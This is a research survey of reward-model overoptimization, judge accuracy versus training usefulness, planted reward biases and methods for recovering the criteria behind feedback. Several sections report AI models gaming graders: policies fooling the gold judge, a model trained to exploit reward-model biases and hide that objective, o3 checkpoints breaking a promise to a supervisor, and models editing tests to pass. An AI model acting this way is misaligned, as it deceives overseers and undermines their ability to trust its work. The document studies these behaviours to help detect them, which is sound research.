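Most studies of overoptimization use this design, as Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They used it to find out where a training judge goes wrong. They collected the answers that policies produced during training and separated out those containing a word or word fragment that would essentially never appear at that point in the judge's training data. The training judge agreed with the gold judge 58% of the time on these answers, not much better than chance, and about 76% of the time on the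 rest. The unfamiliar answers became more common as training went on.

The setup also makes remedies easy to test. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five judges on the same labels with different random seeds and optimized for the lowest of their five scores, so that a policy could not exploit a weakness in only one of them. This stopped the gold score from falling under best-of-n, but reinforcement learning also required a small KL penalty. Dai and colleagues point out that the judges in such a group may still all err in the same direction on unfamiliar answers.

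Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for how the gold score depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model they prove that

gain in gold score ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of gold scores, K is the KL distance allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The limit on data comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the model assumes that the labels reveal nothing about any others. The best a policy can do is find the best of the answers it knows about, and the best of m draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log m) above the average. The formula also suggests how far to optimize, since increasing K much beyond the logarithm of the number of relevant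 comparisons risks overoptimization without promising any gain.

The theory might have failed in practice, because real reward models generalize from labeled answers to new ones. Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, training judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each training judge, they looked for the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers. These peaks closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, even when the labels contained random errors. A plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest judge, while growth in proportion to M or its square root fit much worse. Extra data therefore helps little, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the square root of log M by only 1.4. Because this finding is about the shape of a curve,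 it depends less on the gold judge's particular preferences than a finding about flattery would, but Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it on human preferences.

### A gold judge that could be fooled

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold once policies could manipulate the judge. Their own policies were too weak to do this, but in 2026 Liu and colleagues trained policies that could.

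Liu and colleagues' gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scored examples to train judges built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score immediately, and the others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. Liu and colleagues used the trained judges to train three policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge then graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

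Nearly every policy ended up with close to the maximum score from its own training judge, but scores from the gold judge followed different patterns. For policies trained with non-reasoning judges, the gold score rose and then collapsed, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. A larger training judge raised the peak and delayed the collapse, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented it. For policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

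Tests of the judges before training showed little sign of this. Liu and colleagues had compared each judge's scores with the gold judge's on 738 examples, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and counts near misses as partial agreement. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold score by the end of training |
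|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

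The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that collapsed. The two 4B judges differed by less than one point but led to opposite results.

The 738 examples came from an existing dataset, written before any policy had trained against these judges, so they may include none of the answers that a judge overrates most. Training pushes the policy toward those answers, and the gold score then depends on whether the gold judge overrates them too. A judge that has learned only from the gold judge's scores probably has weaknesses of its own, and when the policy exploits them, the gold judge gives its answers low scores. A judge that has also learned to reason like the gold judge may also learn its weaknesses, in which case both judges overrate the same answers. The experiments show that imitating the reasoning was necessary for a high gold score. They do not directly show that it passed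 on weaknesses, but this would explain what the policies learned to do.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies the gold judge scored highest were not serving the user's request. They rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to guard against this, but it still did not detect the problem. They also tested the best Llama policy on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses a different judge, GPT-4.1, and different prompts. In creative writing, this 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The policies based on the two Qwen models did less well on the benchmark.

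None of this was overoptimization by the usual definition, because the training score and the gold score rose together. But a gold judge is an imperfect measure, and a policy can learn to exploit it even when it trains only against a copy. The gold judge's scores are informative as long as the policy writes answers the judge can assess properly, but nothing inside the simulation shows when that stops being true. In this case, people discovered the problem by reading roughly a hundred answers.

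### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports an even wider gap between a judge's accuracy and its usefulness for training, but its results seem to contradict those of Liu and colleagues. The experiments used short stories posted on Reddit. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, learned from 21,000 pairs of stories to predict which had received more votes, and was right on 79% of new pairs. It then labeled training data for smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned before choosing while others only gave an answer. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the answer-only judges trained policies that the gold judge rated higher. The average gap was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two-thirds of the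 time.

Accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality even among checkpoints of the same judge. An earlier checkpoint of the 4B reasoning judge, which agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs, trained a better policy than a later checkpoint that agreed on 82.3%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning, so the smaller judges had no reasoning to imitate and learned only from whether their verdicts were right. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges also failed when they learned only from scores. In both studies, the highest gold scores went to policies whose training judges worked most like the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that their gold judge and answer-only judges may both fall back on the original Qwen3 models' preferences when judging unfamiliar stories. When they asked a larger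 Qwen3 model to compare the two sets of stories, it chose those from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is little evidence of a difference. In one of the winning runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line.

Such results arise partly because many training algorithms use only some of a judge's output. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Liu and colleagues used, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm credits each answer according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If a judge gives all the answers the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if the score is correct.

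In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge checking each answer against a rubric. The judge either marked each rubric item true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Training with the ratings produced better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 when the judge was gpt-oss-20b. Yet gpt-oss-20b's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings where the researchers compared them, taking the majority vote of three stronger models as correct. The ratings produced fewer ties, so the policy could learn from more groups of answers. Several of the differences between policies were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

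In other tests, accuracy and usefulness did rise or fall together. When the judge checked the whole rubric in one pass, it became less accurate in seven of eight settings, and the resulting policies were usually worse. Asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation generally improved both. Zhang and colleagues graded their policies with gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues' policies learned to fool that same model, but Zhang and colleagues report nothing similar.

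Other studies also find that a judge has to tell a policy's answers apart. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8B judge that had done well on a fixed test gave nearly constant scores within every group examined, while a 1.7B judge trained the best policy. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that a 32B judge was competitive with a 235B one, and attributes this to how reliably a judge applies a rubric and distinguishes between answers.

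*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used questions with an answer key, which can serve as the truth in place of a gold judge. Its judge estimated the policy's accuracy about twice as closely as a comparison judge did, but this only partly translated into a better policy. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so even a perfect judge would have given all eight the same score.

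A judge's accuracy also depends on the prompts used to measure it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained policies with different reward models and measured how much each policy improved under a gold reward model. A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench2, a public test set, was negatively correlated with that improvement. Accuracy on prompts like those used in training was a much better predictor. A researcher choosing a training judge should therefore test it on the policy's own prompts and answers, and check how far apart its scores are within a group.

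### Simulated raters built from large reward models

A gold judge can also supply labels while the policy is learning. Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) built a simulator that supplied labels during learning, but their system updated only the reward model, not the policy. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) train both the reward model and the policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Their simulated rater is a separate reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human feedback, and it chooses between answers in the same way as the earlier simulator.

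The method is designed to ask the rater only about informative pairs. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers. A hundred small networks attached to the learned reward model each predict which of any two answers the rater would choose, and the system asks about the pair on which their predictions vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the predictions varied little for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and much more for "positive" and "Neutral." The system updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. Earlier methods that updated continuously tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every answer.

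They compared this with the conventional procedure, which collects all the labels from the starting policy, fits a reward model once and then trains the policy. The new method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the conventional one achieved with 200,000.

As in the 2024 study, the simulator also graded the final policies and followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the saving may differ with human raters. It applied one unchanging standard to all 200,000 training prompts, whereas real labels come from many people who disagree. Asghari and colleagues made the simulated rater much larger than the policy, which addresses the complexity of human preferences but not their inconsistency.

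The paper's most quoted figure is likely to be an extrapolated thousandfold reduction in labels, with one million matching the results of a billion used conventionally. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the starting policy, then extended the conventional method's curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times the number of training prompts they had. The curves also assume that the win rate approaches 100% as labels accumulate. A policy could get there by becoming better than the starting model on almost every prompt, or by learning what this reward model overrates. The win rate would be high in either case because the same reward model computes it.

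## Experiments that plant a known preference in the reward

Nobody can list everything that influences a gold judge's verdicts. When nearly every story from one of Raychev and colleagues' policies opened with the same line, they had no list of the judge's criteria to check it against. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a preference of their own to the reward, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and training a policy on it. They can then train a second policy on the reward without that preference and attribute any systematic difference between the two policies to it. If someone later tries to work out from the trained model what the reward favored, the researchers can check the answer against the preference they added.

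### A model trained to please its reward model

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic planted dozens of preferences at once in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They invented 52 biases that reward models might have. One was to favor recipes that contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense. Another was to favor Python code with camelCase variable names, although Python programmers normally use snake_case. A third was to mark down answers that advise the user to see a doctor.

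They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 invented documents, including news articles, paper abstracts and company memos. The documents described an Oxford study that had found all 52 biases in real reward models, and stressed that users did not share these preferences. Next, the model learned to imitate answers that exploited 47 of the biases. Finally, it went through 100 steps of reinforcement learning, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet as the training judge. The judge checked each answer against the list and gave a reward for each of the 47 biases the answer exploited. Neither the imitation data nor the reward encouraged the other five.

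Marks and colleagues then measured how often the model exploited a bias when it had the opportunity:

| Stage | 47 rewarded biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The margins of error are 2 to 4 points. The original rates are above zero because some recipes do contain chocolate.

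The main finding, in the right-hand column, is that the model adopted five habits beyond the 47 it was trained on. It would have had no reason to do so if it had learned only those 47. When Marks and colleagues skipped the documents but kept the rest of the training, the model showed much less of this behavior, so reading about reward models evidently shaped what it learned from the reward. They also showed the finished model a news article about a newly discovered bias, such as a fondness for code blocks, and then asked it an unrelated question. The model was more likely to adopt the new preference if the article attributed it to reward models than to, say, mathematicians.

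This complicates the premise that what a model learns depends on the labels, not on who gave them. The model learned different things from the same kind of reward with the documents than without them. A policy might likewise learn something different if it believes a language model is grading it rather than people, even if every label is identical.

### What the auditors found

The experiment also tested whether outsiders could discover the planted preferences. One of the 47 biases was that reward models severely penalize a model for admitting that their flaws affect its behavior, so training also taught the model to hide its objective. Four teams that knew none of this then investigated the model. To succeed, they had to identify more than 90% of the 52 biases and explain one of the held-out ones, the model's habit of adding a rhyme about the poem itself when it wrote poetry.

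Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and they made the decisive discovery after 1.5, 6 and 11 hours. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, spent more than 70 researcher-hours, never found the objective, and identified less than 15% of the behaviors.

The successful teams all found some of the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts in their pretraining sample. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, some of which respond to a recognizable topic. A researcher entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and noticed a component that responded to texts about biased reward models. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning, which did not use the audited model, returned one of the documents as its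 20th result for the same sentence. After finding one document, a team could find the rest of the biases by searching the data or asking the model.

These successes are therefore weak evidence that auditors can recover a judge's criteria from a model's behavior, because the criteria were written down in the training data. People who compare two answers don't write down their criteria. The fourth team was closer to a researcher who has only a model's answers, but it was just one team, and the model it studied had been trained to keep a secret.

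Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization. A classifier counted how many biases each answer exploited, and they paired the two highest-scoring answers to each prompt with the two lowest. After training, Llama exploited the five held-out biases more often, as Haiku had.

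Training the model only to imitate the high-scoring answers had the opposite effect, and it exploited the held-out biases less often than before. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter let through some answers in which a held-out bias could have appeared but didn't. Imitating those answers would have taught the model to leave the bias out. In a pair, both answers usually lacked the bias, so comparing them would have taught the model nothing about it. If they are right, a flaw in the data determined whether the planted preference appeared to generalize.

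Other results differed more between the two models. The news-article test showed an 11-point effect in Haiku but only a small one in Llama, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. This weakens the case that Llama had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Some of Haiku's completions had revealed the biases when researchers had it write the user's side of a conversation or continue a text about the assistant, but neither method worked on Llama after it was trained not to confess. A sparse autoencoder did contain a component that became active where Llama applied a bias, for instance by adding a movie recommendation. But the same component also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and since no blind team took part, it is unclear whether an auditor would have recognized its significance.

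### A preference that travels through scores alone

Anyone who reads a recipe can see the chocolate in it, but Kim and Choi planted a preference that was invisible in what the policy wrote. Their judges favored different animals and scored lists of invented words or numbers. In the main experiments, the judge was a copy of the policy's starting model, given a favorite animal by a system prompt or extra training. Instead of writing a verdict, it scored each list by the logarithm of the probability that it would have written that list itself.

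The policy changes during training for many reasons that have nothing to do with animals, which is why Kim and Choi trained in pairs that differed only in the judge's favorite, say elephants in one run and tigers in the other. Before and after 80 training steps, they measured how much more probable the policy found "elephant" than "tiger" as its favorite animal, as a difference in logarithms averaged over 40 test items. The transfer is

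S = ½ · [(change with the elephant judge) − (change with the tiger judge)]

Suppose the measure rises by 0.10 with the elephant judge and by 0.03 with the tiger judge. Then S is 0.035, and the relative probability of the two names differs between the runs by a factor of exp(0.07), or about 1.07. A researcher who saw only the elephant run might attribute the whole 0.10 to the judge's preference for elephants, although 0.065 of it was common to both runs. In the real experiments, this common movement varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the transfer.

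Kim and Choi trained 8 to 28 pairs for each combination of model, animals, list type and judge. Where they established transfer, it changed the relative probability of the two names by 2% to 18%.

A judge with an animal's name in its prompt finds some lists slightly more probable than it otherwise would. With number lists this comes down to the size of the numbers, and with invented words to letters shared with the animal's name. This affects the policy only if the lists that gain happen to be the right ones for that policy. For the first training step, Kim and Choi derive approximately

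change in S ≈ η · Σ d(c) · k(c)

Here η is the learning rate, and the sum runs over the lists c. For each list, d(c) is half the difference between the two judges' scores after standardizing them within the group, and k(c) is how much making that list more likely would also move the policy toward elephants. If d and k are unrelated, the terms tend to cancel and nothing is transferred, even if the judges disagree strongly. The correlation between d and k, measured before training, moderately predicted how much transfer followed.

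The animal accounted for 0.4 to 4% of the judges' total effect, yet the transfer stopped without it. In two combinations, Kim and Choi also replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that preserved only their order. This made no detectable difference, so coarsening scores this way is not a safeguard.

Changing the judge was more effective. Kim and Choi found no transfer from judges of another model family. They also did not establish transfer in any of 16 tests with larger judges, even though some of those judges came from the policy's own family. Changing the prompts' wording also weakened the animal's effect on the scores. When one judge was told "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and the other was told "You dislike sloths. You like lemurs.", the effect fell to a fifth or less of its original strength.

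The shift also rarely changed what the policy wrote. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 combinations and saw the chosen animal change in two, which could be chance given the number of tests. They then tried judges with a strong preference for being rude, harsh or persuasive, running 40 pairs of runs for each of 12 combinations. After 80 steps, six combinations showed transfer, but in two of these the policy had moved away from the judge's preference. The choices implied by the policy's answer probabilities moved by at most about one percentage point.

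With preference labels instead of scores, the training method made a large difference. For cats, Magistrali and colleagues measured a total effect about 11 times as large when the policy trained on both the preferred and rejected lists as when it only imitated one list from each pair. A second round of labeling and training sometimes strengthened the preference.

A judge can therefore bias an experiment even if it grades the intended quality well. Effects this small are unlikely to overturn a finding that one training method needs a tenth as many labels as another. They matter more when the finding is a slight change in a model's tastes or self-description, because a single run cannot show how much of the change came from the judge's incidental preferences. Researchers can estimate that by training a second policy with a judge whose prompt differs only in a detail that should be irrelevant.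 It is less clear how far the results extend to judges that write a grade. Kim and Choi's judges used the full range of their probabilities, whereas a scale from 1 to 10 would give many of these lists the same score and might erase the differences.

### When the grader and the users disagree

Marks and colleagues trained their model to please reward models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces the same tendency without anyone intending it. A model pursuing a high grade and a model trying to help behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpful answers. To tell the two apart, the researchers planted beliefs in the model instead of preferences in the reward.

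They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that the automated grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python, called a comprehension, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

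The gap is positive when a model follows the grader and negative when it follows the users. Højmark and colleagues usually report it in log-odds, because a percentage already near 0 or 100 cannot move much further in that direction.

The two parties had to disagree because an earlier version of the test, with documents about only one party, had failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership then read that European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and complied. Its behavior changed by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the test could not show which party it was trying to please.

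To validate the new version, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, however, it found that the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model, since gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader before this training and learned to please users least well of the three roles. They may be right, but they trained these copies to test the method against a known answer, and the test is less convincing if a wrong result is attributed to the model.

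The main results come from four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor grew during training, while the gaps in conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the job. In the documents for this test, the grader and OpenAI's leadership had different priorities, with one valuing honesty and the other valuing task completion.

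| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time even before reading any documents, so believing that the grader wanted the job finished hardly changed its behavior, but believing that the grader wanted honesty changed it greatly, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the job finished.

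Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, a nonprofit, trained them on coding tasks. For comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original. These models are a more realistic check than those with planted preferences because nobody had trained them to care about graders themselves.

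The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and it concerns the model's beliefs about a grader that scores code. Policies trained on a judge's opinion of open-ended answers may behave differently. If they behave the same way, replacing people with a judge could change a policy's behavior simply because the policy knows about the replacement. An experiment would not detect this effect by matching the judge's verdicts to people's, even if the match were perfect.

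### Are planted preferences too easy to find?

Planted preferences tend to be easier to separate from answer quality than natural ones. Marks and colleagues left real reward models out of their training because those models give lower scores to answers that include chocolate where it doesn't belong. The planted biases were therefore distinct from ordinary quality, and a classifier could count them. Natural biases often correlate with quality. Longer answers, for example, frequently contain more useful information, so it is hard to tell how much of a rater's preference for them is a mistake.

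Planting a preference can also leave traces in a model's internal activity. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each trained to have a particular trait, including one that had learned to love cats from lists of numbers. They compared each model's internal activity with that of the original model on the first few words of random web pages. The difference alone often revealed the subject of the training. An AI agent that could see this difference was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the specifics. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of these traces but sometimes weakened the trait.

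How easily auditors find a preference depends on how researchers planted it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviors each and had an AI agent investigate each model and submit ten guesses. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting alone and 58% with the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded 83 to 87% of the time on models trained on documents describing their behavior, but the tool helped much less on models trained on demonstrations. Marks and colleagues used both kinds of training, and their successful auditors relied on the documents.

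The objection so far suggests that planted preferences make recovery look easier than it is, but *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found cases where they make it look harder. Training a model narrowly to show one behavior can damage its other abilities, which may make the behavior harder to recover. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 small models that followed hidden decision rules, replacing the original imitation training with direct preference optimization. A tool that reads a model's tentative next words from its middle layers improved most at recovering the rules in the models whose general knowledge and conversation had also improved most. In 19 models from another collection, the tool's success correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. These are only correlations, and other tools did not show the pattern as clearly.

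The experiments also differ in how strong the planted preference is, which is separate from how clean it is. Kim and Choi told their judges to think about one animal constantly, but this instruction accounted for only a tiny share of the reward. Marks and colleagues used a classifier that rewarded almost nothing except the planted biases, and they report that longer training made the answers increasingly incoherent. Wang and colleagues suggest a way to adjust the strength after training, by averaging the trained model's weights with the original's. The larger the original's share of the average, the more natural the model becomes and the less it shows the planted behavior. A researcher could use this to find how weak a preference can become before a recovery method misses it.

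## Recovering the criteria behind feedback in readable form

Ordinary feedback has no list of planted preferences to compare recovered criteria against, so researchers have to check the criteria in other ways. Some write a simple reward formula, train a policy on it and see whether the gold score also rises. Others put the criteria into words and see whether a judge that follows them reproduces the original choices. Criteria can pass either test even if they were not the reasons for those choices.

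### Replacing a reward model with a formula

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried to imitate a gold reward model with a formula simple enough to read. They trained policies on the formula for up to 5,000 steps and every 500 steps compared its score with the gold score on 805 prompts. The formula succeeded if both scores kept rising together, and failed if overoptimization set in. The gold model was trained on AI-generated preference labels, so the test did not involve human choices directly.

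The formula uses four measurements of an answer:

L = number of words / 100

N = number of distinct three-word sequences / number of all three-word sequences

Q = similarity between the answer and the prompt

A = similarity between the answer and a reference answer

GPT-4 sorted the prompts into open-ended ones, such as how to make a good first impression, and ones with a fixed answer, such as how many films a series has. The reward is L · N · Q for open-ended prompts and N · f(A) for fixed-answer prompts, where f rescales A to the range of L. A text-retrieval model measured similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers and multiplying the lists together.

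The parts of the formula limit one another. Pasting a second copy of a 200-word answer below the first doubles L from 2 to 4 but roughly halves N, so L · N hardly changes. Adding new, irrelevant text instead keeps N high but lowers Q.

Kim and Seo tested the formula in stages on two sets of training prompts, one from Anthropic and one from AlpacaFarm. The first two columns of numbers show the rank correlation between the formula's score and the gold score during training, where 1 means they always rose together. The last column shows how often the formula picked the preferred answer on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

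| Reward | Anthropic prompts | AlpacaFarm prompts | Correct choices on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | −0.66 | −0.58 | 52.2% |
| L · N | 0.05 | 0.63 | 51.2% |
| L · N · Q | 0.86 | 0.86 | 45.4% |
| Full formula | 0.99 | 0.97 | 59.5% |

Neither length nor relevance worked as a reward on its own. With length alone, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. The length reward didn't depend on the prompt, so the policy could keep raising it with padding. On the Anthropic prompts, its answers became nearly three times as long as the starting model's and about six times as repetitive, and the share of on-topic sentences fell from 86% to 77%. Earlier work by Singhal and colleagues had found that a length reward did well, but Kim and Seo point out that those runs stopped after at most 400 steps, before the decline would have begun.

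The last column again shows that accuracy was a poor guide to usefulness in training. L · N · Q did worse than chance at predicting choices on RewardBench, where the gold model got 85.1% right, yet training on it raised the gold score. Much of RewardBench covers safety and reasoning, which the formula doesn't measure. On the benchmark's ordinary chat questions, L · N · Q was right 83.5% of the time. A training reward only has to rise and fall with the gold score on the answers the policy produces during training.

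The trained policies also show that the formula is not a copy of the gold model. On the AlpacaFarm prompts, training on either reward raised the gold score. However, training on the gold model's scores lowered the policy's performance on a separate set of language tasks from 34.9 to 17.3, while training on the full formula left it at 34.9. Kim and Seo found a combination of features sufficient to raise this gold model's score on general requests, but their test does not establish that the gold model computes anything like length times relevance.

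### Writing the criteria down for a judge

A formula can contain only the features its designers thought of measuring. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, have a language model propose the criteria instead. Constitutional AI starts with written principles and uses a judge to turn them into preference labels. The inverse problem starts with the labels and looks for the principles, by choosing the constitution c that gives the largest

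agreement(original choices, choices of a judge given c), with at most n principles in c

The algorithm first shows a language model one pair of answers at a time, along with which answer was chosen, and prompts it for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". This produces many near-duplicates, so the algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then goes through the pairs again and records which answer each principle favors, if it applies. The algorithm drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or that predict more choices incorrectly than correctly. It ranks the rest by the number of correct predictions minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

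To test a constitution, Findeis and colleagues give it to a judge and count how many choices the judge gets right on new pairs. This test is weak when the choices are ordinary, because a capable judge already agrees with most of them. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons each labeled by four people, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one. The researchers therefore reversed all the labels. GPT-4o on its own agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices, but with a constitution recovered from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% on 65 new ones. The principles must have given the judge information it did not already have. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same principles, did no better than chance.

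The difference between the two judges suggests that a constitution does not fully determine a judge's choices. Suppose its principles are to prefer accurate, concise and friendly answers, and one answer is more accurate while the other is more concise and friendlier. The second answer wins if each principle gets one vote, but a judge might reasonably give accuracy the most weight and choose the first.

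In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), including Findeis, measured how much depends on this step. Across three preference datasets and six language models, a judge given the recovered principles reproduced 64.5% of new choices, while a majority vote of the same principles reproduced 60.7%. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. Models also interpreted individual principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favored about 73% of the time, compared with 81% for repeated runs of the same model.

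Some of a constitution's accuracy therefore comes from the judge's own preferences. Clifford and colleagues reduced this share by discarding weak principles early and rewriting unclear ones using examples where those principles had failed. With the improved principles, the majority vote reached 64.6% accuracy and the judge 65.5%. The judge's advantage had nearly disappeared, which suggests the judge had been making up for vague or missing principles.

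OpenAI's ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization) searches for a rubric instead of a list of principles, and tries to match a reward model instead of the raters themselves. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, define the goal as finding the rubric with the smallest

average of KL(p, q)

where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the first answer winning, and q is the probability from a judge that uses the rubric. For a single pair,

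KL(p, q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the reward model gives the first answer an 80% chance, a judge that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.09, and a judge that gives it 30% has a loss of 0.53. The first judge picks the same winner as the reward model but still has a loss, because it is less confident. Matching probabilities therefore gives the search more information than matching choices would.

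The search is a reinforcement learning loop. A policy writes candidate rubrics, which can contain any criteria and scoring scheme. A fixed judge applies each rubric to the training pairs, and the rubric's reward depends on how closely the resulting preferences match the reward model's. The algorithm updates the policy to favor rubrics like the successful ones, then rewrites the policy's prompt for the next round based on the latest attempts.

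In one of the two runs Sodhi and colleagues describe, the rubrics became simpler as their accuracy improved. Early versions contained many overriding rules, such as a cap on the total score of any answer that invented a citation. Later versions dropped most of these rules and the explicit weights, and left the judge to combine the criteria. Sodhi and colleagues explain that the rules were easy to misapply. But dropping them moved part of the decision from the rubric into the judge, where nobody can read it. Clifford and colleagues' comparison with a majority vote would be a useful check, because a rubric that works only with one judge doesn't fully describe what the reward model favors.

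### What the raters had a chance to show

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates a dataset's measurable preferences, meaning the ways its paired answers differ, from the preferences raters express in their choices. If two answers are equally polite, choosing between them cannot show whether a rater cares about politeness.

Movva and colleagues identify how the answers in each pair differ before looking at which one was chosen. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder describes each difference using, on average, 4 of 32 possible features. For each feature, GPT-5 examines five pairs in which it is prominent and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if another model can use it to identify which answer in a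 new pair has more of the feature.

They then estimate how each feature relates to the choices:

P(first answer chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b · z + c · l)))

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, l is the difference in length, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. A positive b means raters chose answers with more of the feature more often than length alone would predict.

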